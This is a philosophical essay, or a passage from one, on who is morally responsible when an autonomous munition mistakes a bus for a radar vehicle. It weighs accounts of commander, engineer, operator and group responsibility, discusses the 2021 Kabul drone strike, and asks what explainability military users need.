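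His second reason is that a learning machine may do things that its makers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Royakkers and Olsthoorn reply that designers still limit what a learning weapon can do. The engineers in the bus case had far more influence over the munition than parents have over a grown child, because they decided which images to train the software on and how close a match must be before the munition dives. They could have predicted that the software would sometimes mistake one long, high vehicle for another, even though they could not have predicted this particular mistake.

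The reply does not cover engineers who did everything one could reasonably ask. It also leaves open what careless engineers are responsible for. People who believe in the responsibility gap claim only that no individual user is morally responsible for the particular harm. Oimann complains that many writers declare the gap closed after showing that somebody had duties during design. Engineers who skipped the tests on loaded buses are to blame for a bad classifier. To blame them for these deaths too, one has to show that the skipped tests led to the deaths and that the engineers could foresee such a result. That should not be difficult in this case, because they knew what the classifier was for. Oimann also observes that the line between developers and users is blurring, since some decisions about targets that users once made are now made during development.

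Royakkers and Olsthoorn propose making developers legally liable for malfunctions to encourage care, because developers know the technology best and are best placed to prevent harm. Liability might well improve the weapons, but it would not settle who is to blame when the developers had been careful.

### What the commander controls

Himmelreich attacks the claim that the commander lacks control. His definition is deliberately demanding. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order he can give such that:

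- if he gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if he did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this test, the commander in the bus case did not control whether the munition hit this bus. Had the bus left ten minutes later, or had a cloud covered the road, the same order would have led to a strike on something else or to no strike. But he did control the wider outcome that either some target is hit or none is, which Himmelreich calls probabilistic. To show that such control can be enough for responsibility, Himmelreich describes a killer with two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

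The comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the killer's machine is certain to kill an innocent person. "Some target is hit or none is" will be true after any launch, so a commander who controls this outcome controls little more than whether to launch. Sparrow never denied that the commander controls that decision. Himmelreich shows only that the commander controls whether to impose a risk, and his responsibility then depends on how large the risk was and what he knew about it.

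His idea is more convincing when applied to a whole campaign. Over the 200 launches imagined earlier, at least one wrong strike is nearly certain, and without the campaign there would be none. The officer who approves the campaign therefore nearly controls, even in Himmelreich's strict sense, whether his side attacks a wrong vehicle, although he doesn't control any individual mistake.

The responsibility Himmelreich defends is also milder than the kind Sparrow was looking for. In another of Himmelreich's examples, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers after an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. The head of the team is answerable for this, in that others may ask why he took the risk and he may owe the families an apology, but he is blameworthy only if he was reckless or negligent. So Himmelreich shows that there will usually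 be someone from whom the families of those killed can demand an explanation, which is one of the things Sparrow says they are owed, but not that there will be someone to punish.

On his view, if two commanders launch identical munitions with identical care, and one hits a radar vehicle while the other hits the bus, both have the same thing to answer for because they took the same risk. Many people will resist this conclusion. Those who believe in moral luck hold that outcomes can change what a person is responsible for, and the families of the people on the bus would probably agree.

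To decide whether the risk of using a robot is worth taking, a commander needs to know roughly how often its software errs and in what conditions. Himmelreich thinks that commanders will usually meet the knowledge condition, because everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong target and armies test weapons before using them, but knowing that something may go wrong is little help with that decision. Oimann points out that a commander trains human subordinates himself, while other people largely determine how the software behaves, so it is hard to say how much he ought to know about it. Himmelreich leaves open when exactly a commander is blameworthy, how improbable an outcome may be before the commander stops being responsible for it, and what changes when many people in an organisation make the decision together.

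### The soldier's share

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, starts from how armies already divide responsibility between soldiers and commanders. When a soldier kills wrongly, he bears part of the blame and his superiors may bear another part. Schieman asks who bears the soldier's part when a machine makes the final decision. He answers that the machine is a sophisticated tool and people are responsible for it because they decide which tasks to delegate to it and where.

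One of Schieman's examples is Captor, an American naval mine that entered service in the late 1970s. It lay under water until it detected a submarine, then launched a torpedo that homed in on the sound. The US Navy claimed that the mine could tell Soviet attack submarines from other traffic. Schieman argues that, whatever its error rate, naval commanders were responsible for where and when they laid it, and for keeping it away from civilian shipping. An army could treat the munition over the farmland in the same way. He also compares autonomous weapons to teenagers, whom the law allows to do some adult things but not others. He argues that commanders should likewise permit an autonomous weapon to do less than it appears capable of, because its moral limitations may be hard to see.

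Schieman supports his account of shared blame with a case from the Iraq war. Steven Green, an American soldier, took part in the rape and murder of Abeer al-Janabi, a fourteen-year-old girl, and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. Green had told a combat stress team four times during one screening that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he had said something similar to his battalion commander. His superiors kept him on duty. Schieman holds that they were to blame for doing so, however much blame Green deserved, and that a commander who fields a weapon unfit to distinguish soldiers from civilians is to blame in a similar way.

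The case supports a narrower conclusion than Schieman draws. Green's superiors were at fault because they ignored clear warnings. A commander who deploys a munition after good tests and with sensible limits has not ignored any warnings, and it is unclear what he would be to blame for if the munition then hit a bus. Schieman uses "responsibility" here to mean both the duties that come with command and blame for a death. A commander always has those duties, but people may still die even if he fulfils them all.

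Sparrow objects that it would be unfair to blame such a commander. Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. That may be reasonable to tell officers who accept a command, but it is a weak argument that they deserve the blame, since people can accept a burden they don't deserve. Royakkers and Olsthoorn discuss a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that has the same problem, in which a senior officer should accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does. Others have called this a "moral gambit", and it may be a way of taking responsibility even where nobody deserves blame.

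### The operator at the screen

Sparrow's list of candidates leaves out the operator because his imagined aircraft has none. But he also saw that keeping a human in charge would not necessarily solve the problem. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into moving icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to shoot, but if an icon is wrong, it is hard to say how far the decision was his.

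Royakkers and Olsthoorn think that writers on military robots have neglected remote operators. Killing by video link is stressful, and some engineers have proposed showing operators more abstract images to reduce the stress. Royakkers and Olsthoorn fear that an operator who sees only blips will stop thinking about the people they represent. They also worry that software that advises the operator on whether an attack is ethical can become a "moral buffer", allowing him to tell himself that the machine decided. They argue that if his role is reduced to watching the machine, it is no longer reasonable to hold him responsible for its decisions. They also cite the opposing view that an operator can still be negligent if he relies on a system without checking the facts he needs to judge its risks.

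Both views can be right about different operators. An operator who has three seconds and a single red frame on the screen cannot check anything, but one who has ten minutes, a working camera and a habit of approving everything is negligent, and the fault may have begun with the habit. Royakkers and Olsthoorn conclude that responsibility normally lies with the commander but that gaps "cannot always be avoided". They want armies to agree on clear lines of responsibility before deployment. They do not say in which cases nobody will be responsible, so it is hard to tell how far they disagree with Sparrow.

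### Blaming the machine

Hellström expects people to fill such gaps by blaming the robots themselves. He introduces the term "autonomous power" for the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that an agent can perform on its own. He distinguishes this from autonomy. A landmine is fully autonomous because it needs no human after a soldier has laid it, but its autonomous power is low because it can do only one thing in response to one signal. A cruise missile has more autonomous power, and a naval gun that detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles has more still. Hellström predicts that the more autonomous power a robot has, the more inclined people will be to hold it morally responsible. He thinks the ability to learn will matter most, especially if the robot changes its behaviour in response to praise and blame.

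Hellström notes that people may be inclined to blame robots without being justified in doing so. Sparrow would say they are not justified, because only an offender who can suffer can be punished. Hellström suggests that it might make sense to "punish" a robot that learns from blame. But correcting a machine is closer to repairing it than to punishing it, and the army would want to retrain the software whether or not it deserved punishment. One difficulty for Sparrow is that we also blame and fine companies, which cannot suffer either. Anyone who thinks an army as a whole can be responsible must reject his claim that responsibility requires the capacity to suffer. Rejecting that claim would not make the robot responsible, since it still does not understand what it is doing.

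Hellström cites experiments on whether people blame machines for errors. In a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett, 21 per cent of participants held the computer morally responsible when one computer gave some patients too much radiation and another rejected qualified job applicants. In 2006 Kim and Hinds tested reactions to a delivery robot that made mistakes. People blamed the robot more if it decided by itself whether to continue at a certain point than if it asked a human for confirmation. They also tended to blame a robot less if it explained its behaviour, which suggests that designers can influence whom people blame. Furlough and colleagues (2021), whom Oimann cites, also found that people assign more responsibility to robots with more autonomy.

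The computers in the 1995 study and the delivery robot were not weapons, but Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were considerably willing to hold the system morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. The second result is more worrying for anyone who wants armies to answer for their machines, because if commanders are blamed less when a machine chooses the target, they have a motive to let it choose, however much blame they deserve. The results may not apply to the bus, however, because Sparrow's machine attacks deliberately and the munition made a recognition error.

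Kneer and Christen wanted to test the philosopher John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap". Danaher argues that people want to punish someone for a terrible harm, but that when a robot causes it, there may be no suitable person to punish. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight such reactions deserve. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate about machines partly repeats this dispute, because its participants disagree about the significance of resentment and similar attitudes. On one view, being responsible largely consists in being treated as responsible by a community, so the experiments are direct evidence about responsibility. Hellström works with a version of this view. On another view, responsibility requires control and knowledge, so people who blame the munition are mistaken.

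### Whether every death needs someone to blame

Some philosophers accept that nobody may be responsible for certain deaths but deny that this makes the weapon wrong. Oimann reports several versions of this argument. Sebastian Köhler compares autonomous systems to police dogs and racehorses. If a handler trained a police dog well and kept it on a lead, but it still bit someone, we would call it an accident and not look for someone to blame. Simpson and Müller treat deaths caused by autonomous weapons similarly if the weapon met a proper standard of reliability. Patrick Taylor Smith argues that human soldiers also cause deaths for which nobody can answer, so this is no special objection to machines.

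These replies are persuasive for rare accidents. Sparrow can accept them, because his principle concerns weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. His opponents can then answer that a well-tested munition is not such a weapon. The dispute is therefore about how often deaths occur without anyone being at fault, and analysing the concept of autonomy cannot settle this. Unlike police who use a dog, an army that launches the munition intends to kill, and it lets software determine whom. The army therefore owes more care than the dog's handler, and it can less easily call the result an accident.

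### The commander in the bus case

The commander decided whether to launch and, through the operator, controlled the area, the hours and the type of target. Whether he deserves blame therefore depends mostly on what he knew or should have known about the risk, and on why he took it.

He is clearly to blame if a briefing told him that the software confused loaded buses with radar vehicles and he approved the launch over a bus route anyway, without a pressing reason. He is also to blame, though perhaps less so, if the results were on file and he never asked for them. He then resembles the drunk driver, because he chose not to look when looking would have been easy. But if he did ask, and the test office sent him a summary that left out the buses, the fault lies with whoever wrote the summary.

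The commander's responsibility depends as much on what he knew about the place as on what he knew about the software. If the market bus crossed the farmland every morning at eight, he could have waited until nine or had the operator draw the box further from the road. A commander who ignores such an easy precaution is negligent even if the munition has an excellent test record. If nobody had tested the munition on loaded buses, his responsibility also depends on whether he had good reason to believe that somebody had.

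A strong enough reason can justify taking a risk that he fully understood. If the radar vehicles were about to guide missiles at aircraft evacuating a hospital, and no safer weapon could reach them in time, he might rightly have accepted a small risk to traffic on the road. He would still have to explain this to the families. If he had merely preferred not to wait for a crewed aircraft, he would deserve much more blame for accepting the same error rate.

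He meant to hit radar vehicles, but that only clears him of murdering the bus passengers on purpose. The software selected the bus, but he approved the use of software that selects targets. The engineers may also have been careless, but that would not cancel his fault. Some other facts count for less against him than people may think. His rank gives him duties, and he would be blameworthy for failing in them, but holding the rank is not a fault. Signing a form that accepts responsibility for whatever the munition does is not a fault either, because a signature cannot make a careful decision careless.

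The commander does not deserve blame for the deaths if he made every reasonable check and the manufacturer hid its test results, but he is still answerable for the launch. The families can ask him why he sent an autonomous munition over farmland where people live. He may have a good answer to that, but he does not know why the munition dived at the bus.

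## How an army can take moral responsibility, and why it matters if it cannot

The families of the bus passengers may want an answer from the army rather than from the commander. *Designing for responsibility* also refers to the army rather than to any person in it. But some philosophers hold that only human beings can be morally responsible. If they are right, "the army takes moral responsibility" can only be shorthand for something its members do.

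### Whether an organisation can be morally responsible

Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the opposite view in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that a group is fit to bear responsibility for an action if it meets three conditions:

1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence to judge the options morally.
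3. It has enough control to choose between them.

An army faces such choices when it decides how much testing a munition needs, whether units may use it over inhabited land and what operators must know before they launch it. Often no single general makes these decisions.

Armies also employ people to supply evidence and judgement, such as test engineers, intelligence officers and legal advisers. But one office may hold the evidence while another makes the decision. If the test office knew about loaded buses and the launching unit did not, it is unclear whether the army "knew". This hardly matters for blame, because an army that can share files between its offices should have known. If the manufacturer hid the test results, the army had no easy way to learn about the buses, but it could still judge whether to fly an autonomous munition over farmland at all.

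An army controls its own conduct through orders, training, discipline and purchasing. Its government can order it to fight, but companies also have to obey laws and owners, and people still blame them for their pollution. Once the munition is in the air, however, the army has no more control over it than the commander does.

Pettit argues that "the army" is more than a name for the officers who made the choices, because a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose a panel of three officers must settle three questions by majority vote, and the rules require a launch if the panel answers yes to all three.

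| | Are the radar vehicles there? | Is the munition reliable enough? | Is every safer weapon too slow? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Panel, by majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each officer thinks the launch would be wrong, but the panel still launches. Pettit concludes that nobody on such a panel is individually responsible for the decision, so responsibility must lie with the group. That conclusion seems hasty for three people in one room, since any of them could have seen where the votes were leading and objected. The conclusion is more plausible if three offices answer the questions in different months, which is closer to how armies approve weapons.

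The philosopher Niël Conradie applies this kind of view to autonomous military systems. He holds that control belongs to whoever's decision-making responds to moral reasons, and that sometimes only a group's does. He borrows an example in which three men on a beach see ten children drowning. Each man could save one child by swimming, but two of them together could launch a heavy raft and save all ten. No man alone has a reason to save all ten, because he cannot do it. The group can, so it has that reason and deserves the praise if it succeeds.

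Conradie also thinks that control includes oversight. A magazine's editor is responsible for pages she never read, provided she ran the magazine with proper care for what went into it, and an army can likewise oversee a machine without directing its every move. Conradie compares a commander who gives up oversight altogether to someone who releases trained war dogs into an area and walks away. Such a commander is responsible as an individual, so long as he could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

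That qualification allows for deaths that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Conradie also assumes, without arguing for it, that organisations can recognise moral reasons and respond to blame. For an army, there is at least a practical test of this. Moral reasons affect what the army does if a legal adviser's objection can stop a launch, or if a report of civilian deaths can change the rules for the next one, but not if the army ignores such reports.

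His account is hard on dissenters. Someone who takes part in the decision, votes against it and stays in the group shares the group's blame, and can escape it only by leaving. An employee can resign, though perhaps with serious consequences, but a soldier who walks out may be guilty of desertion. It would be fairer to let a soldier escape the blame by objecting through whatever channels the army provides, especially if he would be imprisoned for refusing the order.

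Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard reject group responsibility for these weapons. They cite the Nuremberg tribunal, which declared in 1946 that men, not abstract entities, commit international crimes. They also point out that the many people who design, develop and deploy a system may not know what they are collectively doing. This is a good objection to treating the manufacturer, the ministry and the army as one agent. It is weaker against treating an army alone as one, because an army has a chain of command so that it can act as one. The tribunal was concerned with punishing criminals, and a court could still try an officer if the army were responsible for the bus.

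### Responsibility that people hold jointly

Miller's account does not require the army to be an agent. In his example, a soldier sees a man digging and reports that he may be burying a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, analysts correctly conclude that he is a terrorist laying a bomb, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. Each does their part believing that the others are doing theirs, and they all pursue an end that none could achieve alone. Each is therefore individually responsible for their own act and jointly responsible for the man's death. The army's rules may assign official responsibility to the commander alone, although the whole crew shares the moral responsibility.

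Miller thinks that armies can create responsibilities by redesigning jobs. If the rules make an analyst responsible for checking a target independently of what the software proposes, the analyst has a new moral duty, and someone has failed if nobody makes the check. He also suggests that the law might punish a whole unit for a wrong, including members who only failed to prevent or report it, with heavier penalties for its commanders.

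Miller (2025) takes almost the opposite view of the gap from the one in *Designing for responsibility*. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, a policy note for a commission that the Dutch government launched, he writes that there is no moral responsibility gap, even if there is a legal one. He argues that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible if they deploy it and it does unjust harm. In his longer article from later that year, he qualifies this claim with "arguably".

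The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Harbers and colleagues mean the legal responsibility of the army or its state, not of individuals. After the strike on the bus, a minister could deserve moral blame for rushing the munition into service even if the state owed compensation and prosecutors had nobody to charge.

Miller's account works best for a small crew with a common purpose, and less well for the rest of the army. The procurement clerk who summarised the test report badly may never have heard of this operation, and did not share the operator's aim of destroying these radar vehicles. If he is responsible for the deaths, it is because his carelessness contributed to them, and he could be responsible in that way without any joint action.

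### The problem of many hands

The clerk's case illustrates what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to a decision, it may be hard to find out who contributed what. Even with a complete record, each person's contribution may be too small, or too easy to excuse, to match the seriousness of the result.

An organisation can be dangerous even when each of its offices is reasonably diligent. Suppose a warning about the munition has to pass through the test office, the procurement office and the training school, and each passes on 90 per cent of the warnings it receives. Only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of the warnings reach the operator. More than a quarter are lost, although no office seems especially careless on its own. Whoever designed the route is at fault if he could have sent the test results directly to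 the operators.

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a paper from the United States Naval Academy, proposes distributing different kinds of accountability instead of searching for one responsible person. The company that designed the weapon might have to compensate the victims, the commander might lose a promotion, and someone else might face criminal charges. To choose a fair distribution, the paper uses the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. A general might like rules that put all the blame on lieutenants, but he would like them much less if he might turn out to be the lieutenant who has to decide whether to send a drone into a building.

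The paper gives an example of a contribution that an inquiry into a single strike would probably miss. Its author teaches future officers to prevent war crimes, and has also seen computer simulations that defence consultants use to compare tactics and, indirectly, to advise on what the armed forces should buy. The simulations contain no civilians, yet an officer may later have to avoid hitting a bus with a weapon that somebody chose partly on the basis of those simulations.

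Dividing accountability in this way could give many people a reason to be careful. But the paper treats people as responsible when an institution fairly assigns responsibility to them, which is different from being morally responsible. An army could have good reasons to withhold a promotion from every officer whose munition kills civilians, even if the officer was not at fault, but this rule would not make a careful officer blameworthy.

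Navies have long had a rule of this kind. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, describes a captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently collides with another ship. US Navy Regulations still make her responsible for the ship, and she loses her command. Filler argues that commanders who let a machine carry out an attack likewise remain responsible for it, and that an accountability gap results from an institution's choices rather than from the technology. He defends the navy's practice by saying that leaders lose their posts if they fail to build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision. That is a reason to blame a captain who trained her watch officers badly, but one who trained them well doesn't deserve blame, even if removing her may help keep other captains alert.

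### Being responsible and taking responsibility

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but we would think badly of him if he shrugged, said truthfully that he had driven carefully, and drove on. We expect him to stop, speak to the parents, and feel connected to the death in a way that a bystander is not. The philosopher Susan Wolf regards this readiness to answer for more than one's faults as a virtue.

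Whether an army is responsible for a strike depends on what it did beforehand, while taking responsibility depends on what it does afterwards. An army can take responsibility outwardly without having a conscience, and it owes the victims' families this even if every officer took reasonable care. An army that was thoroughly to blame can also refuse to admit anything.

In 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard proposed that people take responsibility before a strike, through what they call a "moral gambit". The people who design, develop or use an autonomous weapon know that it may do things nobody can predict. They may go ahead only if they first freely accept moral responsibility for the unpredictable effects as well as the intended ones. They must accept it as individuals, and any blame that follows is a judgement on their own character. Superiors cannot order them to accept it, and it does not come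 with a rank.

Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because using a lethal weapon would mean gambling with other people's lives. They classify a weapon by its purpose rather than its effects, so a munition meant only for destroying equipment counts as non-lethal. The munition that killed the bus passengers might therefore qualify, but only if the radar vehicles had no crews and the army had reduced the risk of such deaths as far as it could.

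The main difficulty is that accepting blame in advance does not make a careful officer blameworthy. Offering to be punished for your crime would not make me guilty of it, although I can take on your debts by promising to pay them. Taddeo and Blanchard themselves say that it would be unfair to demand full moral responsibility for effects that nobody could foresee. Volunteering may remove the officer's right to complain, but it is hard to see how it makes the blame deserved.

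The philosopher Maximilian Kiener defends the weaker claim that people can make themselves answerable at will. An officer who accepts responsibility in advance would owe the families an explanation and an apology, and perhaps some help, without being guilty of anything. This claim keeps the useful part of the gambit and is easier to extend to an army, which can promise to explain and to pay even if it has no character to judge.

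Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind*, doubts that the gambit would work in a real army. If an officer accepts responsibility but suffers no consequences when the weapon goes wrong, the officer has taken responsibility largely in name only, though Chomanski grants that the officer's conscience and outside criticism matter somewhat. He expects armies to be lenient, because commanders often decide whether to pursue cases in which their own judgement might be questioned.

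Chomanski fears that if armies did enforce the gambit, officers would become too cautious. He compares the officer to a drug regulator, whom the public blames for approving a dangerous drug but seldom for delaying a good one. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An officer who fears blame might similarly leave a weapon unused when it would have saved lives. The danger is real, but many people would accept some excess caution about launching weapons that nobody can fully predict.

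People in an army are also less free to refuse than the proposal requires. If a colonel asks a captain whether she is willing to accept responsibility for a new munition, she knows that saying yes will help her career. And if she agrees, she takes on the share of the blame that belongs to the officers who bought it.

### The drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. The missile killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, along with two other adults and seven children. People piloted the drone remotely, chose the target and ordered the shot. The US military's response shows that an army can do much of what taking responsibility requires and still leave much of it undone, even when the weapon is not autonomous.

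The first official account was wrong. US Central Command announced that day that the strike had eliminated an imminent threat to the airport from the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and that large secondary explosions indicated that the car had been carrying explosives. Three days later General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called it a "righteous strike". On 10 September *The New York Times* published evidence that Ahmadi had been loading containers of water.

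A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, told reporters that the strike had been a mistake. He apologised and said that he was "fully responsible for this strike". Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin also apologised and ordered a review. According to the Pentagon's summary of a meeting in October, a senior Pentagon official told the head of Ahmadi's aid organisation that the dead were innocent and that the Pentagon would offer their families condolence payments. Such payments are not an admission of legal liability.

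Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, presented the results of his inquiry on 3 November. He found no violation of law, including the law of war. He attributed the error to mistakes in execution, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The team had expected an attack with a white Toyota and interpreted Ahmadi's actions that day accordingly. He also disclosed that the video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that strike teams include people assigned to question the team's assumptions.

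In December the Pentagon announced that nobody would be punished. Austin had left the recommendation to McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, who found no grounds to penalise anyone, according to a newspaper report that Chomanski quotes. McKenzie made this recommendation after publicly declaring himself fully responsible.

If Said was right that the errors did not amount to negligence, punishing the analysts would have been unjust, so the lack of punishment does not by itself show that the military evaded its responsibility. But the military was judging itself, and it had defended the strike until journalists disproved its account, so outsiders had little reason to trust its verdict even if it was correct. They might have believed the same verdict from a body outside the chain of command.

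The military did better at explaining the strike, though it kept much of the inquiry secret. Said could ask people what they saw and why they believed it, and compare their answers with the video. After the strike on the bus, he could have asked the commander why he approved the launch, but he would have had nobody to ask why the bus looked like a radar vehicle.

Austin published a wider plan in August 2022 to reduce harm to civilians, with a new centre to study how to do it. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon was preparing to close the centre. New leaders may not keep their predecessors' promises to change, which is one reason to build some of the change into equipment and standing rules.

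### Reasons to mind the gap

Harbers and colleagues do not explain why the legal-moral gap is undesirable, but one good reason is that an army that can explain a wrong strike can prevent similar ones. At the 2 per cent error rate imagined earlier, 200 launches would produce an average of four wrong strikes. Suppose half of these errors involve vehicles carrying loads on their roofs. An army that discovers this after the first strike can retrain the software or avoid roads where such vehicles are common, and so reduce the average to about two in the next 200 launches. If it cannot explain the strike, it has to accept an average of four, or restrict the munition without knowing which restriction will help.

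The families have a claim on the army even if an explanation would not save anyone else. *Why the Responsibility Gap is Not a Compelling Objection*, a student essay by Rao that won an honourable mention in an Oxford ethics competition in 2023, states the common view that we owe it to the victims of atrocities to punish those who carried them out. Punishment may be out of place after an honest mistake, but the families can still expect the army to tell them what happened and to treat it as a wrong to put right. Money does not satisfy this claim if the army cannot say why their relatives died.

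An army that cannot explain a death is also tempted to find a scapegoat. If nobody can establish what went wrong in the software, it is easiest to blame the operator who pressed the button. An army that understands its weapons has less excuse for doing this. Filler warns that senior leaders may plead that they lacked knowledge and control, leaving those at the bottom of the hierarchy to be held accountable.

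### Reasons not to mind it

Every case of liability without fault is a gap between legal and moral responsibility, and few people object to most of these gaps. A company that blasts rock in a quarry may have to pay for a neighbour's broken windows even if it was careful, because it profits from a dangerous activity and the neighbour does not. Abolishing the liability would close the gap, but the neighbour would then have to pay for his own windows. In war, abolishing liability would be much worse than leaving the gap.

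The premise is therefore too broad. But the quarry company, though not at fault, can usually find out why the rock flew so far and use a smaller charge next time. The gap is harmful when the army must pay for a death that it can neither explain nor keep from happening again. Harbers and colleagues would have a stronger argument if they objected to this inability and not to liability without fault.

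Two philosophers disagree about whether gaps are always bad, though they write about the responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame. Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create such gaps but argues that they need not be a problem. The other, replying to Königs, thinks this position is incoherent, since a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. The reply depends heavily on the word "gap", which already suggests that something is missing. If a new munition killed far fewer civilians than the weapon it replaced, and the few remaining deaths were nobody's fault, it would be strange to bring back the old weapon just to have someone to blame.

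John Danaher goes further and argues that a responsibility gap can be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and people who have to make them may suffer for years. Handing such a choice to a machine can spare them. This has some appeal when a hospital has too few ventilators and some patients must go without one whatever the doctors do. But an army can usually choose not to launch. The discomfort of deciding to kill is also one reason officers look again at the target, and an army that removed that discomfort might launch more often.

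## Systems that their users cannot understand

Harbers and colleagues say that two designs hinder moral responsibility, one of which is a decision support system that its user cannot understand. In the bus case, the officer who sees the red frame and the label "radar vehicle, 94 per cent" doesn't know why the software chose that label. It may have matched the outline of a folded mast, or it may have learned from pictures in which most radar vehicles happened to stand on dirt tracks. He doesn't know what the number means either. It could be the share of radar vehicles that the software found in tests, the share of its red frames that proved correct, or a score that is not a probability.

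Because he does not know what the software bases the label on, he cannot tell when the label is wrong. If he knew that it depends on detecting a folded mast, he would check the roof of the vehicle and perhaps notice the suitcases. Instead, he orders the strike without knowing that it will kill the passengers of a bus. People deserve blame for a killing only if they knew, or should have known, what they were doing.

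This alone does not excuse him, because he knows that he cannot judge the label. He may be able to check the vehicle by other means, or refuse to order the strike. His ignorance excuses him only if he could not reasonably have avoided relying on the label, or if his superiors had given him good grounds to trust the software.

### Workings, reasons and failures

Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, defines explainability as a system's capability to give details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. But a person may understand different things about a system, such as how it works internally, why it produced a particular output, or under what conditions it fails.

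A person can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. A pilot may not know what is inside an altimeter but still know that it gives a false height if he has set the wrong air pressure. An engineer may be able to print out every number in an image classifier without knowing that it confuses loaded buses with radar vehicles. Software that highlights the roof of the bus gives a reason for this red frame, but doesn't show how often roofs cause the classifier to make mistakes.

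People largely cannot understand how modern image recognition works. Schraagen writes that humans cannot comprehend a network that calculates with tens of millions of parameters, and that small changes to a picture can easily fool one. Many systems are opaque even to their developers, according to *Peering Inside the Black Box*, an article on the Australian defence site The Forge. If taking responsibility for such a system required understanding how it works, no army could do so, and requiring comprehensibility would amount to a ban. It is more useful to ask what each person in the army needs to understand.

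The operator mainly needs to know the conditions in which the system fails, and they must be ones he can recognise at the time, such as loaded roofs, low sun or dust. He does not need to understand how the system works internally, but the reason for a particular output is useful if he has time to check it, because he then knows where to look.

A commander approves the launch of an autonomous munition before its software has selected a target, so there is no output yet to explain to him. He needs to know in what conditions the munition fails and roughly how often, and to compare this with what he knows about the area. For example, a warning that the munition may misidentify loaded buses will not help him unless he knows that a bus route runs through the area.

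The procurement officer needs the most, because the other two depend on what he finds out. He needs engineers who can examine the software's workings as far as anyone can, and a contract that gives them the training images and test results. The engineers should also check the reasons for thousands of individual outputs. If the software keeps highlighting the dirt track instead of the vehicle, they can find the fault before it kills anyone.

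Wood (2024) similarly argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations mainly help the people who design a system or look for faults in it, while those who deploy it need to be able to predict what it will do. If a weapon flies unsupervised, nobody can read its explanations until the flight is over. Wood also fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality and assume that anyone trained on one explainable system can handle another.

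Wood illustrates prediction with his dog, Buddy, who has six kinds of sniffing. Wood can tell when Buddy has found food and needs to go on the lead. He could write down that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but a stranger would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?" Handlers learn the difference by spending a long time with their dogs, and Wood thinks soldiers should get to know their machines in the same way.

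This is good advice for operators, but Wood treats the aftermath of a mistake as a matter of finding the fault. The army also has to tell the families why the munition dived at this bus, which requires knowing the reasons for that particular output. An operator could predict the munition's behavior as well as Wood predicts Buddy's and still be unable to give the families that explanation.

### When not understanding is the army's fault

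A commander who doesn't read a test report is to blame for his ignorance, but for some systems no such report exists. Suppose the manufacturer tells the ministry that nobody can explain why the software picks its targets, and withholds the training images as a trade secret. The ministry, impressed by a demonstration, buys the munition anyway. After the strike on the bus, it cannot excuse itself by saying that the software was impossible to understand, because it knew this when it signed the contract. It is like a general who orders attacks on the word of a single interpreter whom nobody else in his army can check.

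Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that the human operators of an autonomous weapon remain ultimately responsible for what it does, because it can act only within its programming. Machine learning moves the actual decisions away from the operators but does not reduce their responsibility. They must therefore accept blame, and if necessary punishment, for acts that they could neither directly control nor reasonably expect to predict. Bellaby regards this as a reason not to replace humans with such weapons.

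His description of the operators' position is also a good argument for excusing them. An operator who did not choose the weapon and could not predict what it would do would be taking the blame for other people's choice. The fault lies with those who chose the system knowing that nobody could understand it, and perhaps with those who ordered its use over farmland.

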